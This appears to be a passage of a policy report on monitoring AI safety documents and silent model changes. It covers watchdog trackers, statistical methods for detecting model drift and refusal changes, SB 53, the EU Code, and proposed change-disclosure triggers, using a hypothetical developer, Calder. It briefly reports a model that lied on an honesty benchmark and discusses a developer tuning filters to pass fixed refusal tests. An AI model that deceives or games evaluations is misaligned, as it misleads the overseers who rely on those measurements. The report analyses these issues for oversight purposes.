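| Watchtower | Safety policies of the major AI companies | Written analysis of changes and violations | Analyses of events in February 2026 |
| Open Terms Archive | 56 documents from 12 AI services | Memos by contributors | Two captures a day in August 2026 |
| ConductAtlas | 59 AI platforms | A summary and a severity label | Changes logged up to 16 October 2026 |
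| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices of leading developers | Scores | Last newsletter in September 2025 |

Watchtower is the most useful of the four for safety commitments, because its writers also check whether a company has followed its own policy. Software that only compares texts would have missed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example.

Open Terms Archive tracks changes on the most regular schedule, but its AI collection began only on 11 November 2025, so it can't show when Anthropic removed its White House commitments earlier that year. Because its server is in Germany, it may also miss wording that a company shows only to visitors from other countries.

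ConductAtlas covers the most companies, but much of what it records has little to do with safety. Of the ten changes in its AI feed between 24 September and 16 October 2026, six were to privacy policies, three to terms of service or commercial terms, one to Anthropic's usage policy, and none to a safety framework or system card.

### How document monitoring fails

If a company moves a document, the tracker's software may save an error page, or keep saving an old copy that the company forgot to delete. Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to "restore failing terms", presumably documents that its software can no longer capture properly. A company can also publish a new document at an address that no tracker checks. A tracker that checked only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have missed the separate compliance framework that the company published in December 2025.

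Software that visits public web pages also can't read a document behind a login or a request form. ConductAtlas advertises daily monitoring of more than 352 platforms in *AI & SaaS intelligence*, but on its AI page it promises only to check daily where it can. That page lists Google DeepMind as "monitoring pending", with one document and no provisions extracted from it, so a customer can't rely on the service to notice a change to DeepMind's safety framework.

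Important edits can be hard to tell from cosmetic ones, even when each update has a severity label. In October 2026, ConductAtlas labeled an update "medium" severity after the software company Cursor changed the date of its privacy policy and reworded a passage about payment information. Eleven days earlier, it had given the same label to an update in which Cursor removed a statement that the company did not sell personal data.

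Trackers can also go out of date. In June 2026, Reletter's directory entry *AI Lab Watch* showed that Stein-Perlman had published nothing in the newsletter for nine months, but still listed it as active and weekly. It's unclear why he stopped, or whether he still updates the scores. An unfunded project run by one person can easily end when that person turns to other work, though that may not be what happened here.

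Another project, DailyBench, ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. Its creator stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

### Detecting a change in a model's answers

Comparing documents can't reveal a change that the company never wrote down, such as the faster snapshot Calder introduced in May. Researchers look for such changes by sending the same prompts over time, but even an unchanged model's answers vary. The model generates words partly at random, and their probabilities can shift slightly depending on what other requests the server is handling. Researchers therefore have to compare many answers from before a suspected change with many from after it.

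*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap way to do this. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest first tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. The researchers send the prompt "x" and collect N responses before and N after the moment they want to check. For each token i, they calculate the average log probability before, a_i, and after, b_i. The size of the shift across n tokens is

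S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

Suppose the averages for three tokens are −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 before and −0.5, −1.2 and −3.4 after. Then

S = (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.27

To test whether ordinary variation could produce this shift, the researchers pool all 2N responses, randomly split them into two groups of N, and recalculate S. They repeat this many times. If only three in a thousand splits give an S of 0.27 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

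The researchers used a stricter rule to monitor real services, because they had no independent record of when the models had changed. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so they would not have flagged the shift in the example. They reported 37 suspected changes, but this rule may have missed many smaller ones.

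They also tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after the prompt "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
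| Longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The largest model in this test had 8 billion parameters, so the method may be more or less accurate on the much larger models that leading companies sell. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 percent of working endpoints returned them.

Chauvin and colleagues later found a way to detect changes using only the text of a model's answers. They look for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are tied. With the model's randomness setting at zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, but a tied prompt gives either of the two at random. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then only one of the tokens appears.

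Researchers checked for changes using five prompts for which a model was about equally likely to give either of two tokens. They sampled each prompt 50 times as a reference, then three times at every check. If the two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times on a given prompt a quarter of the time, but on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. In tests on nine small models, the method had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best existing method that used only text reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

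Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. Only one was directly confirmed, by Together AI's notice about the redirected Mistral model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, so a small watchdog group could afford to monitor hundreds of models.

### What a detected shift leaves open

A shift in these figures doesn't show what the company changed. One of the 37 suspected changes was at a host called Chutes, where the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers thought this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Nebius, one of the hosts that declined to give details, said only that it makes changes regularly.

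The size of a shift is also a poor guide to safety. Log probabilities can reveal a single step of further training on one ordinary conversation, which is unlikely to make a model dangerous, but they would probably not reveal a loosened chemistry filter. These methods are best used to prompt a proper safety test, as the researchers suggest.

Monitoring refusals comes closer to measuring safety. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social topics. It starts a new round every two weeks and records how often each model refuses. It uses a fixed version of each article, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

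Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. The system confirmed that GPT-5 refused less than earlier models, as OpenAI had announced, and also detected changes OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more articles about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion. Dai and colleagues point out that concern about the war in Gaza was high in August and that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills around the time of the second change. Both explanations are guesses based on timing, and a change to a general filter might have had the same effect.

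Some apparent changes could also come from how AI Watchman counts refusals. It searches answers for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers collected from each model's first round. If a model later refuses in different words, its refusal rate will seem to fall. Each topic also has at most ten or so articles, so one extra refusal can raise its rate by ten percentage points. In its first round, GPT-4.1 gave the article's length as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. From 15 August, the researchers shortened such articles and tried again. That should have lowered the refusal rate, so it doesn't explain the rise for Israel, but it makes results from before and after that date harder to compare.

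### Contracts that restrict testing

Researchers who monitor a model usually have to accept its provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied had terms that might deter independent testing. Of the six, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. Its terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, a hosting company, has a similar ban.

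The other five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Such a clause probably doesn't apply to a university group that publishes refusal rates, because the group isn't building a rival product. But the company can cut off the group's access before any dispute over the wording is settled. The figure of six out of nine is therefore a fair count of companies whose terms might discourage testing, but not of companies that prohibit it.

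Companies enforce these clauses, at least against rivals. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. Because OpenAI was a competitor, the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat academics the same way. Dai and colleagues monitored OpenAI's models despite the company's clause, but Abraham and Bucknall still want legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

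Technical limits can also hinder outside monitoring. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the cheap one-token checks there. The checks still worked through OpenAI's own API, and there's no evidence that OpenAI made the change to stop monitoring.

### Whether exposure leads to corrections

Anthropic's White House commitments are the best example of a company restoring text after outsiders noticed it was gone. Anthropic may have had other reasons for putting the text back, but the publicity probably helped.

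Other companies responded with an explanation. After Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026, the Midas Project asked whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update. When the group followed up, Google added that further tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. The Midas Project suspects that the updated mode had been running on this new model all along. Google's answers included information it hadn't volunteered, but it had probably planned the card already.

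OpenAI went less far over GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous but doesn't seem to have corrected the text. Press coverage may have sped up the late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but it didn't lead OpenAI to publish one for GPT-4.1.

Criticism did not lead xAI to follow its own rule. The company's August 2025 framework set a 50 percent limit on dishonesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project thought such a model might be more dangerous, because people let coding models act on their own. xAI later dropped the limit.

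These cases suggest that exposure is more likely to make a company explain itself or restore a missing text than change a product decision. But watchdogs or journalists chose to publicise most of these cases, and nobody can compare them with similar lapses that went unnoticed, so it is impossible to say how often exposure works.

Exposing broken commitments can also discourage companies from making clear ones. xAI had published a numerical limit, which let outsiders show that the company had exceeded it. They would have had nothing to check at a company with vaguer rules. AI Lab Watch partly avoided this problem by scoring every company against the same list of actions, so a company couldn't improve its score by promising less.

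## Legal duties and proposed rules for keeping documents current

The European Union and California have rules that require at least the developers of the largest models to correct their documents, and New York will follow in January 2027. Watchdogs and journalists can embarrass a company into making corrections but can't require them.

### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Freshfields explains, requires companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe to draw up technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code fill in a standard form covering matters such as a model's licence, technical specifications, uses, data and computing power, according to the site's *An Introduction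 to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. They keep the form current, store it for at least ten years, and show it on request to the EU's AI Office and to businesses that build on the model. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter rules for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code must update its report on such a model if its argument for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. If the company itself is changing the model, it must finish updating the report before putting the new version on the market.

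The Code also covers safety frameworks. As Zhu summarises it, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the update within five business days. Kennedys, another law firm, says signatories must do the assessment sooner if they have reason to think their framework has become inadequate.

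Little of this reaches the public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to reduce risk, with an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". California relies much more on publication than the code does, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also notes.

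California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

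All developers the law covers, regardless of size, must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card counts as this report if it includes the required information.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new state office can write more detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The law firm Davis Polk reports a threshold of $500 million, as in California, and describes the same yearly review and the same duty to justify material changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing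 for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before the final version, gives the same 30-day limit.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Under the AI Act as adopted, the European Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine under that text is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

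No regulator appears to have announced a fine for an outdated safety document. The closest case is the Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, but that was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, not whether it had kept the framework current. Outsiders might not notice enforcement that regulators don't announce. For example, large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries.

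### Two changes at Calder

Suppose Calder earned $800 million last year, trained Tern with more than 10^26 operations, and signed the EU Code. In May it loosened Tern's chemistry filter but kept the model's name. In October it published version 1.4 of its framework, which removed a threshold from version 1.3 that required full danger tests for any model that answered more than 60 percent of a set of expert biology questions correctly.

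| Change | Rule | What Calder must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser filter | SB 53 | Probably nothing | Nobody | None |
| Looser filter | EU Code | An updated report on Tern, if the change is important enough | AI Office | Update finished before release, then sent within five business days |
| Deleted threshold | SB 53 | The new framework and a justification | The public | 30 days |
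| Deleted threshold | EU Code | The new framework and a changelog | AI Office | Five business days |

SB 53 probably doesn't require a report on the looser filter because it requires one only when a developer substantially modifies a model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a filter outside the model isn't obviously part of the model under that definition. The law also leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Calder could write a definition that covers only new training, which would exclude the filter.

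Other parts of SB 53 might still apply. If Calder promised a filter of a certain strength in its framework, loosening the filter below that strength would break its duty to comply with the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A safety page that still describes the old filter would mislead anyone who read it in June. But the page was true when Calder wrote it, and the law exempts reasonable statements "made in good faith". A court would have to decide whether leaving an old statement online counts as making it again.

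The EU Code is more likely to cover the filter, since loosening it could undermine Calder's argument that Tern's risks are acceptable. However, Calder is the first to judge whether it does, and if it decides the change is too small to matter, the AI Office may not hear about it. Customers and the public probably won't hear about the change either way.

In California, the deleted threshold is easier to spot because the new framework is public. Calder has to explain the deletion only if it is a material modification, which SB 53 doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). Deleting the threshold that triggers a full round of tests would surely qualify. But Calder could justify version 1.4 by writing that it had "modernised its approach to evaluation", and readers who relied on that justification would not learn that the threshold was gone.

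The 30-day limit also lets a developer launch a model under rules it has not yet published. Calder could adopt version 1.4 on 1 October, release a new model on 10 October without full danger tests, and publish that version on 31 October. For three weeks, outsiders would judge the launch by a rule that Calder had already dropped.

### Revisions before and after California's law

SB 53 has so far shown no sign of making developers' accounts of their revisions more complete. On Zhu's strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 92 of 153 material changes (60 percent) were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect, compared with 160 of 239 (67 percent) in the five revisions afterwards. The share of changes that developers didn't mention at all rose from 23 to 35 percent.

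These figures can't show that the law made things worse. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, so part of the difference comes from comparing different companies. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's strict rate rose and Google DeepMind's fell.

A high rate also doesn't mean that a developer broke the law. SB 53 requires a company to justify a change to its framework, but the company can do so without listing what changed. The EU Code calls for an explanation of how the framework changed, but Zhu argues that a general description would be enough.

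Microsoft switched from discussing its framework every six months to discussing it yearly, and attributed the change to "regulatory obligations". This suggests that a legal minimum can lower a company's own standard. SB 53 and the EU Code allow at most twelve months between reviews. Neither required Microsoft to make the change, since a company that holds two reviews a year already meets a yearly requirement.

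Microsoft may still hold these discussions more often than it promises, and one company's schedule doesn't establish a trend. But Microsoft's own stated reason is better evidence of the law's influence than the timing of a revision published near a legal deadline. A legislature that wants more frequent reviews will probably have to require them.

### Listing every material change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Readers could then check each entry against the text. For version 1.4, Calder's entry might read: "Section 3: deleted the 60 percent biology score that triggered full danger tests. Weaker." Calder could still add its reasons, but readers would no longer have to work out which change it was justifying.

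The list would also help auditors, who could ask why Calder had stopped doing tests that only an earlier version required.

The extra work should be modest, because the people revising a framework already know which sentences they are changing. Labeling a change is harder when it strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another. Zhu marked 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments as mixed, so developers would need that option too. Otherwise the labels seem workable, because when two AI models recoded a sample of Zhu's entries, their labels for what had happened to each commitment closely matched Zhu's (an alpha of 0.92).

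Long lists are a more serious problem. Meta would have needed 81 entries for its 2026 revision, and a company could easily put an important deletion between two trivial ones. A rule could require developers to list changes to danger thresholds, required tests and their consequences first. It could also exclude wording changes that don't affect a commitment, as Zhu's definition of a material change already does.

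A redline shows every edit but doesn't explain its direction, so Zhu isn't quite right that one would automatically satisfy the proposed duty. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 left readers to work out the direction of two of the five material changes. Zhu also warns that a developer could comply in form only, by publishing a redline that marks every comma without pointing out the changes that matter. Requiring a short list of those changes along with the redline would prevent most of this, and readers could use the redline to check that the list was complete.

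Security is a weaker objection here than for a system card because the framework is already public. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the unredacted version for five years and describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

The EU could test the idea without a new law. The AI Office already receives every framework update from the Code's signatories, so it could calculate each company's silent revision rate from the texts and changelogs.

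### Triggers for changes to a model

A list of framework changes wouldn't reveal Calder's looser filter, because the framework's text stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall found in their scorecard that companies announce new models more reliably than they announce changes to existing ones. They propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
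|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Run a full safety evaluation again |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter, a search tool or the routing | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They leave the exact thresholds open, and setting one is difficult. In an invented example, a regulator has a test of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 on each of ten subjects, and requires a new evaluation if a model's refusal rate falls by three percentage points or more. With the old filter, Tern refuses 91 requests in each subject, or 910 in total. With the new one, it refuses only 66 chemistry requests and as many of the others as before. Its total falls to 885, a drop of 2.5 percentage points, so no new evaluation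 is required even though Tern now answers 34 harmful chemistry requests instead of nine.

The regulator could apply the threshold to each subject separately, but smaller tests vary more by chance. If p is the refusal rate and n is the number of requests, the typical random difference between two runs on an unchanged model is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.91, that is 1.3 points for the whole test and 4 points for a single subject. An unchanged model would appear to drop by three points on the whole test in about one in a hundred comparisons. It would appear to drop that much on any given subject in almost one in four, so a comparison across ten subjects would nearly always produce at least one false alarm.

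A threshold of 12 points for each subject would reduce false alarms to one or two in a hundred comparisons across all ten. Chemistry fell by 25 points, so this trigger would catch it. (The calculation treats the two runs as independent. Using the same requests both times would usually reduce the noise.)

Developers could also learn to pass the test. Calder might tune its filter to block the 1,000 requests but not similar ones. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the requests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they concede neither would fully solve the problem. Changing the requests also makes it harder to compare a model with its earlier version. A regulator could keep one secret set fixed for comparisons and rotate the others.

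The component trigger doesn't depend on a test, so Calder would have to disclose the looser filter just because it had changed a filter. That makes this trigger the most useful of the three for silent updates. It would also produce the most disclosures of trivial changes, since a large developer may edit its system prompt or routing many times a week. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect, as Anthropic found with its instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short. A sensible compromise would be to log every change for regulators and auditors and publish only those that affect a safeguard or activate another trigger.

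Publishing a change to a safeguard can create a security risk. If Calder announces that it has loosened its chemistry filter, attackers learn where to look. Calder could inform the regulator immediately, give the public a general description, and publish the details once it has fixed any weakness. It shouldn't keep the details secret indefinitely, though, because attackers can find a loose filter by trying it.

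Cost is a fair objection to the capability trigger. For a few dollars a year, outsiders can check whether a model's answers have shifted, but a full safety evaluation takes experts and time. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist the expense and the greater exposure to audits. A badly designed trigger could also discourage improvements. If Calder had to repeat every danger test after tightening a filter, it might decide not to tighten it. Tightening a filter should therefore require only a record and a quick check for side effects, with more required for loosening one.

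The proposal works best for models that customers use through the developer's own service. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can modify them, and the developer can't report changes it doesn't know about.

### Protecting outside testers

Triggers are more credible if outsiders can check them, but many developers' terms of service discourage such checks. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public policy. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a set period.

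These conditions would stop a rival from copying a model and calling it research, but they would also exclude some useful work. ConductAtlas charges for its alerts, and an auditor that a company pays may not count as non-commercial. A company that learned about a test beforehand could also adjust the model first, so testers should be able to give notice afterwards, with enough time for the company to fix anything dangerous before the results come out.

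Brundage and colleagues would make safe harbour protection depend on testers following established good practice, and they warn against creating a gap in liability. Someone who extracts instructions for a weapon and posts them online shouldn't escape responsibility by calling it a test. A safe harbour wouldn't give testers access to information behind an API. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors should have secure access to confidential information, as financial auditors do. The auditors would publish their conclusions without the sensitive details.

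### Maintenance fields in Evaluation Cards

A standard format could at least make it obvious when a document is out of date. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that combines test results from many sources into one record for each model and each benchmark, or standard test. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper's reporting framework includes a group of items on later use and maintenance, and the tool has a "lifecycle_status" field that shows whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, no longer recommended, or replaced by a newer version.

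Many cards don't show whether a model has been replaced. With this field, a reader who found Tern's March results could see at once that Calder had replaced the model. But three options aren't enough to describe a model that is still on sale with a weaker filter, so the field would also need a date and a link to the change.

Reuel and colleagues fill in most of their records automatically, because developers have rarely adopted forms they have to complete by hand. But developers provide the status field voluntarily, and the tool leaves it out when they don't, so the information about upkeep depends on companies that may be neglecting that upkeep. The tool could instead show "status unknown" and the date of the newest result.

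Missing test details also make old results hard to update. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. If Calder doesn't record how it ran a test in March, its staff may not be able to tell in June whether Tern has changed or only the test has.

### Drug labels as a comparison

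Abraham and Bucknall point to aviation, drugs and medical devices as industries that already have formal rules for disclosing changes. US labels for prescription drugs are a particularly close match for Zhu's proposal. At the top of the label, the manufacturer must list recent major changes to important sections, such as the warnings and the recommended dose, with the date of each. A line in the margin marks the new text, and the change stays on the list for at least a year. A doctor who knows the drug can see what is new without rereading the whole label.

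Under the label rules, a manufacturer with new evidence of harm can usually add or strengthen a warning as soon as it has notified the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, but it generally needs approval before removing one. AI developers could similarly add safeguards immediately but give notice before weakening them.

Drug labels are an imperfect precedent for model cards because a label usually changes when people learn something new about the same pill, while a card can become outdated when the model itself changes under the same name. A drug company that altered its pill's ingredients in a way likely to affect safety would need approval first, but no regulator approves each new snapshot of a model. The FDA can also rely on clinical trials and reports of side effects, while AI developers still disagree about which tests best measure danger. Copying the format of a drug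 label would be easy and useful, but copying the approval process would require much better evidence about what to approve.

### A maintenance routine for Calder

Calder could meet most of the existing duties, and prepare for the proposed ones, with a fairly simple routine that starts with naming one person responsible for each document. The EU Code already requires signatories to assign ownership and monitoring roles, but the owner also needs the authority to publish a correction without asking the product team that wrote the original claim. If the owner moves to another model, a named successor would take over the same day.

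Each document would show the date of its next review. A yearly review would satisfy the current laws, but Tern changed twice in its first three months, so Calder should review the card every quarter while people are using the model. Calder could review the framework less often, as long as it also does so before any major launch, early enough for outsiders to comment on changes.

Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled one, including a new snapshot behind an alias, a change to a filter or system prompt, a corrected test score, a newly published attack, and a missed public deadline. Before an engineer could release a change to Tern, Calder's software would check whether any public document described that part of the system and, if so, alert the document's owner. This would tie document updates to releases, which already have deadlines and people in charge.

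Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and that the findings should lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Calder could do the same with its own results by printing the snapshot and filter version beside every score. If either changed, the card would show the score as out of date until somebody reran the test or explained why the score still applied.

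Calder would keep every published version at a permanent address, including those replaced only to fix a typo. It would store unredacted originals privately for ten years, long enough to meet both the EU Code's requirement for safety records and California's five-year requirement for redacted documents.

Finally, a single public page would record changes to all of Calder's documents, with the date, the old and new wording, the direction of the change and the reason. It would also list promises that were coming due. In May, the page would have shown customers that Tern's chemistry filter was looser. In June, it would have shown the refusal rate falling from 97 to 91 percent because of a scoring error. On 1 July, it would have marked the outside laboratory's report as late and given a new date. Later that month, it would have recorded that version 1.3 of the framework was weaker because it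 required danger tests every six months instead of every three.
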